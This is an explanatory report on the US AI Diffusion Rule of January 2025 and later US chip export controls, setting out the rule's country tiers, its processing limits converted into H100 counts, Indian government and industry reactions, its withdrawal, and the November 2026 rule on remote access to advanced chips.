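# MediaNama's reporting on US AI chip export controls and India's access to computing power

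## MediaNama and the January 2025 rule that limited India's chip imports

In January 2025 the United States published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The agency began withdrawing it on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule never restricted an Indian buyer, but for four months Indian companies, officials and journalists had to work out what the limits would mean, and some got the numbers wrong.

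MediaNama is an Indian publication on technology policy and digital business. According to Publishing Next, Nikhil Pahwa, a former editor of the site ContentSutra, founded it in 2008, and its readers are digital-industry decision makers, policy specialists, entrepreneurs and investors. Nieman Lab's *Are you a Western news company looking to expand to India?* (2015) likened it to "one part TechCrunch, two parts Business Insider", plus a good deal of policy analysis. Policy now seems to come first, since Pahwa (2025) lists its subjects as AI, payments, e-commerce, telecom, media, speech and privacy. Pahwa also led India's net neutrality campaign and co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, according to Pahwa's personal website.

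Searches found no MediaNama article on the AI Diffusion Rule, and MediaNama's website did not open. It is therefore unknown whether MediaNama covered the rule or what it told readers about India's position.

### Why India buys its GPUs abroad

Training an AI model means repeating simple arithmetic on enormous arrays of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed to draw images on screens, does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Running a finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic, so it needs chips too. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) says of GPUs, "We do not make them," and compares them to a stove and data to the ingredients.

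That was still true almost two years after the rule. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said in November 2026 that the country aimed to develop its own GPU within two years (IANS, *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions*, 2026). India has many chip designers, but Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) describes the country as strong in AI applications and dependent on imports for its computing power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Indian AI strategy rests on the little-examined assumption that foreign chips and models will always be for sale, and cites the January 2025 rule as one of two reasons to doubt it.

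India could not have avoided the rule by buying chips made outside the United States. BIS claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment, and the rule (BIS, 2025) applied that claim to advanced chips bound for anywhere in the world. So a GPU shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Mumbai would have needed American permission.

### What the United States wanted to prevent

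The opening pages of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cite US intelligence assessments that more capable AI models could, in hostile hands, serve military and intelligence purposes, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The US already restricted chip sales to China. The new rule was meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries, according to an AFP report from the day of the announcement, which Fortune ran as *Biden administration announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025). On that reasoning, India was more a possible transit point than a threat itself.

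The rule also had an industrial motive. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it essential that the United States not offshore the technology and that "the world's AI runs on American rails". These goals are in tension, because the first calls for keeping the biggest computing clusters at home while the second calls for selling American chips nearly everywhere. Most of the rule's numbers are an attempt to do both.

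### Three groups of countries

BIS named eighteen partners whose companies could buy unlimited numbers of advanced chips for use within the group: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. By default, it would refuse all applications for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. It would normally approve purchases by all other countries, but only up to a limit.

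Commentators called these groups tiers and put India in Tier 2. The rule does not list the middle-tier countries; India falls among them because it is on neither of the other two lists. This placement was disappointing for India because it and the United States describe each other as strategic partners. TrendForce's *Why the U.S. Bars India from Unrestricted Access to AI Chips* (2025) relays a Voice of America report on the reasons, and Hsiao, in *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties*, discusses the decision alongside India's enduring ties with Russia.

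### How the limits convert into chips

BIS did not count chips. It counted total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the amount of arithmetic a chip can do per second, weighted by the length of the numbers it works on. Press reports translated the limits into Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of the time. The exchange rate is easy to recover. BIS would have let an approved data-centre company hold 1,582,500,000 TPP in one country at the end of 2025, and the figure in circulation for that limit was 100,000 H100s:

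1,582,500,000 ÷ 100,000 = 15,825 TPP per H100

Dividing the limit for the end of 2026 by the reported 270,000 H100s gives exactly the same number as dividing the limit for 2027 by the reported 320,000. Applying that number to the rest of the rule gives the following results.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | What the limit covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 | one buyer, each calendar year |
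| Licences | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 | all licensed chips in the country, 2025 to 2027 together |
| Licences, with a government agreement | up to 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 | the same |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | one company in one country |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | the same |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | the same |

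The familiar figures of 1,700, 50,000 and 100,000 chips are therefore correct if the buyer purchases only H100s. Newer chips are more powerful, so fewer of them fit within a limit, as *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (Sahu and Rao, 2025) pointed out within weeks of the announcement. An executive at an American semiconductor firm told Carnegie Endowment (2025) that India would reach the ceiling at roughly 17,000 next-generation chips, which implies about 46,500 TPP per chip, nearly three times the figure for an H100.

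### Small orders

An Indian company that wanted up to 1,700 H100s a year would not have needed a licence. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) sets out the conditions. Before the first shipment, the buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance for the year and would not pass the chips to a prohibited user. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping, and had to give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, which is about 200 H100s. BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

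The exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country, according to the US Census Bureau's notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. This would have inconvenienced small firms in particular, since a start-up that buys its servers from a local reseller could not have used the exception.

The allowance below this threshold was generous, as a January 2025 column in Business Standard pointed out, though the column slightly overstated the case by calling these imports "unregulated", since they still involved paperwork. At the column's price of about $25,000 per H100, a company could have spent about $42 million a year before needing a licence. Small orders also did not count towards a country's limit, because BIS counted only licensed chips. Thirty Indian companies buying their full allowance would have brought in 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the national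 cap.

### Licences within the country limit

Above that threshold, a company without special status had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for India totalled 790 million TPP, and after that its policy was to refuse. The count began on 1 January 2025 and excluded chips that had arrived earlier. Each application needed a purchase order or equivalent contract, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on it, so it would have been hard for one firm to reserve a large share of India's limit before it had a contract to buy the chips. All buyers without special status shared the limit, and BIS intended to publish a running total.

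India could have raised its limit by up to 100% by giving the US government assurances. The published rule had a heading for countries that had done so but listed none. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states only that the agency was not yet setting figures for 2028 and later, because security needs and the industry were changing.

### Approved Indian data-centre companies

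A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a national validated end user. BIS would approve the company in advance instead of requiring a licence for each shipment. The allowance rose every quarter in 2025 and 2026, from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s to 320,000 in 2027. Each figure limited the total a company could have installed at that time, so the 270,000 for 2026 included the 100,000 for 2025. These chips did not count against the country limit.

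In return the company accepted close supervision. Its data centres had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Companies had until January 2026 to meet this and two related security requirements. The company also had to remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese manufacturers from its supply chain, and have no ties to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that US regulations single out. BIS wanted lists of current customers, reports every six months and access for on-site reviews. It also wanted evidence that the chips had stayed in India, and suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby.

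The rule is unclear about whether the Indian government would also have had to sign an agreement. BIS wrote in the application rules that it "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a company, but the attached guidelines make an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. An Indian applicant would have been wise to plan for the stricter requirement.

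Some reporting mistook these company allowances for national limits. India Seatrade News quotes Chandak of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry body, as giving 100,000, 270,000 and 320,000 as the limits for India, and Hsiao presents 320,000 as what a middle-tier country could buy. India's total could have been higher or lower than these figures. Two approved companies could together have held 640,000 H100s by 2027, but if no company had been approved, India would have had only the 50,000 and whatever came in through small orders.

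### American cloud companies in India

Indian firms can rent computing power instead of buying chips, so the rule also affected India through its limits on American cloud providers. A company based in the United States or a partner country could apply for universal status, a single approval for data centres in many countries. With this status, it could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. An American company with this status also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission* gives Amazon Web Services and Microsoft as examples of the companies affected.

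For a large provider, 7% is a lot. A provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India, and BIS would not have counted these against the Indian limit either. The percentage would have constrained a provider that wanted to make India one of its main hubs, or one with several middle-tier countries competing for its 25%.

The Business Standard column added that Indian firms could continue to rent servers abroad freely. This was correct for nearly all of them, and BIS stated that renting capacity to run models was not prohibited. The exception was training the most advanced closed models, whose internal parameters the rule put under export control. Approved companies needed BIS's authorisation to train these models for a customer headquartered outside the partner group.

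### The "annual" cap

The most common mistake in Indian coverage was to describe the 50,000-GPU limit as annual. Outlook Business wrote that the curbs would limit India to 50,000 GPUs "annually". IT Voice's *U.S. AI Chip Export Curbs Pose Challenge to India's AI Growth* uses the same word, as does a later post on the community site of Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association. It is unknown whether MediaNama also made this mistake.

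The regulatory text rules out an annual quota. The allocation of 790 million TPP is "for the period from 2025 to 2027", and BIS added that it meant a cumulative installed base that did not renew each year. Treating the limit as annual would allow 150,000 H100s over three years, three times the real number. The mistake may have come from the small-order allowance, which did renew every January, or from the company allowances, which rose from year to year.

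Other writers had the cap's period right from the start. Sahu and Rao wrote "until 2027", and Jatin Grover gave the same period in a Financial Express explainer three days after the announcement. *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* (Mathew, 2025) summarises Grover's explainer as describing a cap of 50,000 GPUs "till 2027". Grover expected the cap would not harm India because the government's first order was for only 10,000.

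## January to May 2025: how Indian government and industry responded

Like Grover, most of the officials and industry leaders who commented between January and May 2025 thought India could manage in the short term. The main disagreement was over what would happen once Indian companies wanted data centres as large as American ones. No MediaNama article on these reactions turned up either, so this section relies on other outlets and government documents.

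India had some time to object. The rule took effect on 13 January, but Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) gives 15 May as both the compliance date and the deadline for public comments. Donald Trump took office a week after the announcement and could change or drop the rule.

### The government's response

The first official comment came from unnamed officials. On 16 January, they told the news agency PTI that the commerce and electronics ministries were looking into the matter, adding "We are evaluating the impact", according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export Sources* (2025).

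Another unnamed official told the Economic Times that the rule was "not an immediate crisis" but that India should raise it. Outlook Business, which quotes the remark, adds that MeitY had shared its concerns with the office of Ajit Doval, the national security advisor. Doval led India's side of the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), a technology partnership with the United States, and the official said India would use that channel. The news aggregator Medial summarises an Economic Times report that India would discuss the cap with the incoming Trump administration. Neither The Week nor Outlook Business quotes the foreign ministry.

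The mood may have been more anxious than these remarks suggest. Das (2025), in *Trump, Biden moves steer India's AI policy*, wrote that policymakers and chip businesses were worried and that MeitY was considering its options. Like many others in India, Das concluded that the country should use diplomacy to address the immediate risk and develop its own technology for the long run.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said India was exploring whether it could develop its own GPU within three to five years, and described plans for 25 Indian chipsets, according to Storyboard18's *WEF 2025 Davos Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines ambitious plans for AI*. An Indian GPU on that schedule would have arrived between 2028 and 2030, after the period for which the US had set limits.

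Vaishnaw had an obvious chance to discuss the rule when Kartikeya Sharma, a member of the upper house of Parliament, asked about the state of India's AI hardware and the delivery schedule for the government's 10,000 GPUs. Vaishnaw's written answer of 7 February, MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), covers GPU numbers, prices, skills and supercomputers in some detail but does not mention the American limits. The government may have preferred to negotiate in private, or the ministry may no longer have seen much of a threat to the programme, because most of the chips were in India by then.

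### Two industry leaders, two kinds of worry

Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association (IESA), expected little short-term effect. But he worried that data centres needing hundreds of thousands of GPUs would run into the quantity limits and that their Indian owners would fall behind foreign competitors, according to KNN India's *U.S. AI Chip Export Restrictions Threaten India’s AI & Tech Growth* (2025). He also worried about the uncertainty of licences and trade negotiations. He told India Seatrade News that Indian stakeholders had already made one representation to MeitY.

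Chandak was fairly hopeful that Indian companies could become validated end users, the status with the largest allowances. Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls* (2025) gives the reasoning: India does not re-export computing chips, is not a manufacturing hub for them, and has large Nvidia and AMD design centres.

The first of these reasons was open to challenge. Shah's Business Standard column, *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected*, mentions reports that an Indian company had bought 1,100 Nvidia chips in Malaysia and sold them to Russia for $300 million. That is about $270,000 each, more than ten times the price Shah gives for an H100, so the goods were probably servers containing several chips. An American official reviewing an Indian application would have known of the case. Shah thought that more Indian companies would win approval if the government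 stopped such resales.

Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian technology company HCL, was much more alarmed. He told Digital Terminal that the restrictions brought back "the old licensing regime to haunt us again", and compared them to the export controls that India had faced on space and atomic technology. He said Indian engineers overcame those controls by creating their own technology. He worried most about the precedent, because a country that could withhold GPUs could later withhold the machines that make semiconductors, which would end India's plans for chip factories.

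Chowdhry proposed that India design its own chips using RISC-V, a free and open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras had already developed processors based on it. Chowdhry wanted the government to raise its design subsidy from ₹30 crore to ₹50–150 crore and open it to large companies as well as start-ups. India might then have its own Nvidia or AMD in ten years.

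Sahu and Rao also recommended RISC-V as a long-term investment. It would free Indian designers from licence fees, but only partly from American export controls. The limits applied to any sufficiently powerful AI chip, whoever designed it, so an advanced Indian GPU made in Taiwan would probably have needed the same permission as an Nvidia one. Chowdhry's plan also needed Indian factories that did not depend on American tools.

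Some warnings overstated the rule's effects. The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules* warned that Indian start-ups might lose access to Meta's Llama models and that Indian companies could not build models in data centres owned by firms from partner countries. But the controls on model parameters covered only closed models, and Meta publishes Llama's parameters. Nearly all Indian companies could also still rent foreign computing power. The article's other prediction was more plausible. It said Indian AI specialists would move abroad to work where the chips were, but the rule did not last long enough to test this.

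*Computational Resource Control*, a paper from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, made the more careful complaint that BIS had not made clear how it set country allocations and company allowances. A government can hardly negotiate a higher figure without knowing what it depends on.

### The American companies that wanted to sell

Chip suppliers objected more loudly than the Indian government did. NVIDIA called the rule "misguided" in a statement that opened by praising the first Trump administration's approach to AI. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) quotes the company's argument that the rule "would do nothing to enhance US security" and would "only weaken America's global competitiveness". Oracle, which runs data centres, predicted that Chinese competitors would take most of the world market.

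These companies stood to lose sales, so their forecasts call for some caution. But they shared India's interest in looser limits, and they had better access to the new president. Microsoft urged Trump to relax the limits for India, Switzerland and Israel, according to Medial's summary of press reports. The company had just announced a $3 billion investment in Indian cloud and AI infrastructure, including a fourth data-centre region by 2026. KNN India saw this as a sign of continued confidence in India, but it also gave Microsoft reason to worry, because an American cloud provider could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power there. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the predominant view in India was that the rule would make it harder for American technology firms to build AI infrastructure and develop models in the country.

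Fortune was less optimistic about Trump. It suggested that because he liked bargaining, he might keep the limits and offer middle-tier countries extra chips in return for trade concessions.

### The argument that India would hardly notice

Ajay Shah, a researcher at the XKDR Forum, argued the opposite of Chowdhry. He pointed out that Indian firms could rent servers abroad, place small orders, or run finished models on cheaper chips such as Nvidia's H20, whose sale to India the US did not restrict.

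Shah thought that talk of Indian leadership in AI was somewhat exaggerated and that policy should aim at prosperity, not pride. India's services exports reached $341 billion in 2023–24, and he expected them to double in a decade. Most of this work is for companies based in rich countries. A bank such as JP Morgan would set up its AI data centres in, say, the United States, and its Indian staff and contractors would connect to them. India had built its software industry in the same way, on processors and operating systems that Western firms developed, and, as Shah put it, "No CPUs were given to firms by the government."

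This is a good answer to the claim that the rule threatened Indian growth in the next few years, but a weaker one to people who wanted India to train its own large models, since Shah mostly replied that India was not a contender. The software analogy also depends on AI remaining a tool for Indian service workers. If models do much of the work instead, the owners of the models and chips will collect more of the income.

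Shah made two errors about the limits. Both made the rule look stricter than it was, so correcting them strengthens Shah's case. In the column, Shah treated the allowance of 100,000 chips, rising to 320,000, as shared by all Indian data-centre companies, but each approved company would have had its own. Shah also wrote that companies wanting more than 1,700 chips a year would need validated status, but they could have applied for an ordinary licence instead.

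### The government's 18,693 GPUs

The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, approved cloud companies to offer GPU time at agreed prices, a process Indian officials call empanelment. It did not plan to import chips itself. Nineteen companies applied and ten qualified. Vaishnaw announced the result on 30 January, little more than two weeks after the US published its rule, as Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Empanels About 19,000 GPUs, Plans to Develop 6-8 LLMs* reported. The ten companies had offered 18,693 GPUs against a target of 10,000, at prices MeitY put at 42% below the market on average. NeGD (2025), a government digital agency, later gave the first-round total as 18,417.

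CIOTechOutlook's *India advances AI mission with indigenous models and enhanced GPU power* lists 12,896 H100s, 1,480 H200s and some other chips in the offer. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so BIS would have counted the two alike. Together they equal 14,376 H100s, or 29% of what BIS would license for India up to 2027. Even if all 18,693 GPUs had been as powerful as an H100, the share would have been only 37%. A single approved company could have held five times as many by the end of 2025.

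In fact the programme would have used much less of the limit, because most of the chips were already in India. MeitY told Parliament that the bidders had installed 14,461 of them by early February, three months before anyone would have needed a licence under the rule. That left 4,232, or about 8% of the country limit. At most two companies could have been waiting for more than 1,700 chips each, so the rest could have used the exemption for small orders if they bought directly from the exporter. Vaishnaw gave a lower figure on 30 January, when he said that roughly 10,000 GPUs were immediately available. On that figure, up to five companies might have needed licences, but their chips would still have fitted easily within the limit.

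Late deliveries were exposed to the rule. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports that companies received their letters of intent on 7 February and had six months to install the GPUs. Their deadline was therefore 7 August, almost three months after the rule's compliance date of 15 May. Jio Platforms and CtrlS had not yet deployed theirs when the article appeared. Had the rule survived, shipments to these two companies after 15 May might have required certificates or licences. BIS would normally have approved them, so the likely result was delay.

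It was unclear whether 18,693 GPUs were enough for India's ambitions. Vaishnaw pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its model on just 2,000, but Sahu and Rao cite a report that DeepSeek used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s for its R1 model. If the larger figure is closer to what a company needs to develop such a model, counting experiments as well as the final training run, India's entire licensed allocation for three years was about enough for one company like DeepSeek.

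### Jamnagar and the private data centres

Reliance, the Indian conglomerate, and Nvidia intended to build a 1-gigawatt AI data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Outlook Business listed it among the projects that might suffer under the US chip export limits.

A gigawatt is a measure of electrical power, so comparing the plan with the limits requires estimating how many chips it could run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts. At that rate, one gigawatt would run about 700,000 H100s. But by 2025, a company planning a new data centre would have been buying newer chips, such as Nvidia's B200. Sahu and Rao estimate that an allowance of 100,000 H100s would cover 43,500 B200s. If each B200 needs about 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt would run about 500,000 of them, equal in computing power to about 1.15 million H100s.

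The table converts each limit into the size of data centre that it would have allowed, in megawatts (thousandths of a gigawatt).

| Limit | H100-equivalents | Data centre using H100s | Data centre using B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one year | 1,700 | 2 MW | 1.5 MW |
| All licences for India, 2025 to 2027 | about 49,900 | 70 MW | 43 MW |
| One approved company, end of 2025 | 100,000 | 140 MW | 87 MW |
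| One approved company, end of 2026 | 270,000 | 380 MW | 235 MW |
| One approved company, 2027 | 320,000 | 450 MW | 280 MW |

Reliance could not have filled Jamnagar by 2027 under any of these limits. With approval from BIS, it could have run a little over a quarter of the site on B200s. That would still be a very large data centre. Sahu and Rao note that 320,000 H100s would be three times the size of Colossus, the xAI supercomputer that was then the world's largest public AI cluster. A site of this size takes years to build, so the 2027 limit might have had little effect on the first phases. BIS had set no figures for 2028 onwards, which would have made it hard for Reliance or its lenders to commit money to later phases.

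Without approval, the rule would have constrained Reliance almost from the start. India's whole licence allocation would have equipped less than a twentieth of the site with B200s, and Reliance would have had to share it. Sahu and Rao describe the licences as first come, first served, so one large order could have used up most of the allocation. That would have left little for later rounds of the government's programme or for Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E Networks, which were all expanding into AI cloud services. Yotta and E2E also supplied the government's programme.

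Much therefore depended on how quickly Indian companies could win approval. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that the US government would approve any of them without assurances from the Indian government, and expected the American security standards to strain smaller data-centre operators. They advised India to seek approval for strategic projects first and to negotiate through iCET and the Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia). An executive at an American chip firm told the Carnegie Endowment that India would soon exceed the country limit in any case, partly because of growing demand for newer chips to run AI models and agents at scale.

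## The rule's withdrawal in May 2025 and the US controls that followed

In a press release dated 12 May 2025 and posted the next day, the US Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would later repeal and replace it. India therefore never learned how quickly its companies could win American approval. Indian companies have since been able to buy advanced chips without a national limit, but the rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and the United States has added other controls.

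Searches found no MediaNama article on the withdrawal, so it is unknown whether MediaNama treated the matter as settled. Some other Indian outlets did.

### What the Commerce Department announced

Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* quotes two more specific reasons from Commerce: the rule would have "stifled American innovation" by burdening companies with new requirements, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason was close to India's complaint.

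The department promised to issue a replacement "in the future" but gave no date, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. An Indian company planning a large data centre therefore knew the old limits were gone but not what would replace them.

Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued with the announcement. One concerned the use of advanced chips to train AI models, and another advised companies on how to keep chips from being diverted. The third applied General Prohibition 10 to advanced Chinese chips. That US rule bars people from dealing in goods they know to be involved in an export violation. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably developed or produced its Ascend AI chips with unlawfully obtained American technology, so using them anywhere in the world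 could break US law. The penalties include fines, prison and loss of export privileges.

Accounts differ on how firm the guidance was. Outlook Business' *Trump Rolls Back Biden Era 'AI Diffusion Rule'* reported that any use of Ascend chips "violates" the controls, while the law firm O'Melveny wrote "likely violates" and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote "risks violating". Even the mildest wording would deter an Indian data-centre company that also wanted Nvidia chips, so the guidance made it hard for India to turn to Huawei if the US imposed new limits. But it had little effect on India at the time, because Indian companies had mostly been buying Nvidia chips.

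### Relief and warnings in India

India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms* called the withdrawal a major relief for cloud companies and data-centre operators. O'Melveny named India among the countries exporters could keep shipping to without BIS authorisation. Takshashila Institution welcomed the withdrawal as good for India's strategic autonomy.

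Both Indian business reports misstated the rule's legal status. The rule had been in effect since January, and BIS had not yet repealed it. Outlook Business wrote that the United States had "formally revoked" the rule, and India Business & Trade described it as a proposal that had been due to take effect on 15 May.

Industry leaders told India Business & Trade that India still urgently needed to become more self-reliant in AI, because demand for computing power was growing and companies worried about control of their data. ORF America's *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* also cautiously said that the withdrawal "may appear a respite" for India and the Middle East. It noted that Trump's recent tour of the Middle East had produced several large chip deals. If Washington now preferred to negotiate country by country, India might do better than under the old limits,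 but it would have no published limit to plan around.

Swarajya's *Trump's AI Gambit* warned about the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, and the prospect of chips that the United States could track or disable remotely. A power to disable chips would worry India more than an import limit, which does not affect chips already installed. Swarajya also argued that DeepSeek's success showed the value of better algorithms, which India could work on without anyone's permission.

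### The rule that remained in force

A US agency cannot repeal a published regulation with a press release, and Commerce accepted this. It told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was finished. Its announcement was less clear, because Commerce used the word "initiated" for the rescission in the PDF version and "announced" in the web version.

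In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule through special procedures.

GAO answered on 12 May 2026. It found that Commerce did not yet have to submit the planned repeal to Congress because the repeal was not final. But it concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. That decision applied to every exporter, governed future conduct and came with no further process that might change it.

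Commerce had argued that it was merely explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited GAO's earlier decision on a 2018 Justice Department memo that ordered "zero-tolerance" prosecution of people who crossed the border illegally. GAO replied that the memo changed how prosecutors used their resources but not what the law required of anyone. Exporters, by contrast, no longer had to follow the AI Diffusion Rule's licensing and reporting requirements in practice. Commerce had also predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which weakened its claim that this was an internal matter.

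The decision created a legal risk for companies selling to India. An exporter that shipped a large order there without a licence after 15 May 2025 had arguably broken a regulation that the government had said it would not enforce. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case. It also noted that companies could argue they had relied on Commerce's announcement, which seems a strong defence. The risk fell mainly on sellers. Indian buyers could continue ordering chips, though a cautious supplier might have asked for more paperwork.

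Congress could also have tried to restore India's limits by overturning the non-enforcement policy. Warren had GAO's opinion printed in the Senate record on 18 May, according to Congress.wiki (2026). But a resolution of disapproval needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so Trump would probably have had to sign a measure against his own administration's policy. BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026, which settled the question for new shipments.

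### Drafts and clarifications in early 2026

Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. According to the government's regulatory agenda, the plan was to repeal parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and create a "more streamlined framework". Reports of a draft system for reviewing chip exports and of an American export programme followed in March. The draft had no legal force, so Indian buyers did not have to do anything new.

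Unlike their Indian competitors, subsidiaries in India of companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo did need a licence to buy advanced chips. On 31 May BIS confirmed that this requirement, which dates from 2023, still covered such subsidiaries wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule had left this in doubt.

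### Pax Silica

India's diplomatic position had improved by then. In February 2026, at the AI summit it hosted, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains. Construction World's *India Joins Pax Silica To Secure Global Silicon Stack* (2026) lists the coalition's aims as making supply chains less concentrated and preventing economic coercion. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw described the signing as more than ceremonial.

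Carnegie Endowment argues that Pax Silica, despite its name, was always more about AI than semiconductors. It notes that the declaration uses "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once. It adds that others have called the group a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Joining was a clear gain in status for India, which the United States had put in its middle tier thirteen months earlier.

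The benefit to an Indian chip buyer is less clear. Membership does not replace a required export licence or protect a country from new requirements. Singapore also signed the declaration, and in November BIS listed it among countries with a high risk of diversion.

### Restrictions on models and customers

In June 2026 a US directive restricted foreign access to models made by the American AI company Anthropic, exposing India's dependence on access to foreign services as well as chips. Ajay Shah's answer to the chip limits was to rent computing power abroad, but this works only while the foreign supplier is allowed to serve Indian customers. If a company loses access to the closed American model its product is built on, it cannot run the model on its own chips because it does not have the parameters.

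Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) presents the Indian reaction as a dispute between two technology leaders. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, had wanted India to become the world's capital for uses of AI. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, an Indian company that trains its own models, had warned of "technological colonisation". Business Today thought the restriction made Raghavan's warning more credible. *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026) argued similarly the following month that India should stop asking only which applications it could build on other countries' infrastructure.

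The dispute is partly about cost, and Nilekani's approach is much cheaper. It remains sensible for products that can switch between models, but is riskier for a bank or government department that would have to stop work if one supplier withdrew. Indian customers of Anthropic should ask the company or their cloud provider which models they may use now, and keep a tested alternative, such as a model whose parameters they can download.

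Chip buyers may also need the manufacturer's approval. Nvidia introduced a customer whitelist in July 2026, so an Indian company should ask Nvidia or its server supplier whether it qualifies before committing to a delivery date.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, is the biggest change since the withdrawal. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and targets Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad because they cannot import the best chips. Following an executive order, BIS writes "super intelligence" in this rule where it previously wrote "artificial intelligence".

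A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP (total processing performance). At the same 15,825 TPP per H100 as before, this is

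12,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 758 H100s.

The threshold is only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which is very low for a large data centre. If Reliance's planned site at Jamnagar reached one gigawatt, it would pass the threshold by renting less than 0.1% of its computing power to Chinese customers. BIS also adds together data centres that work as a linked system, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them.

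The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If an Indian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. BIS decides on applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

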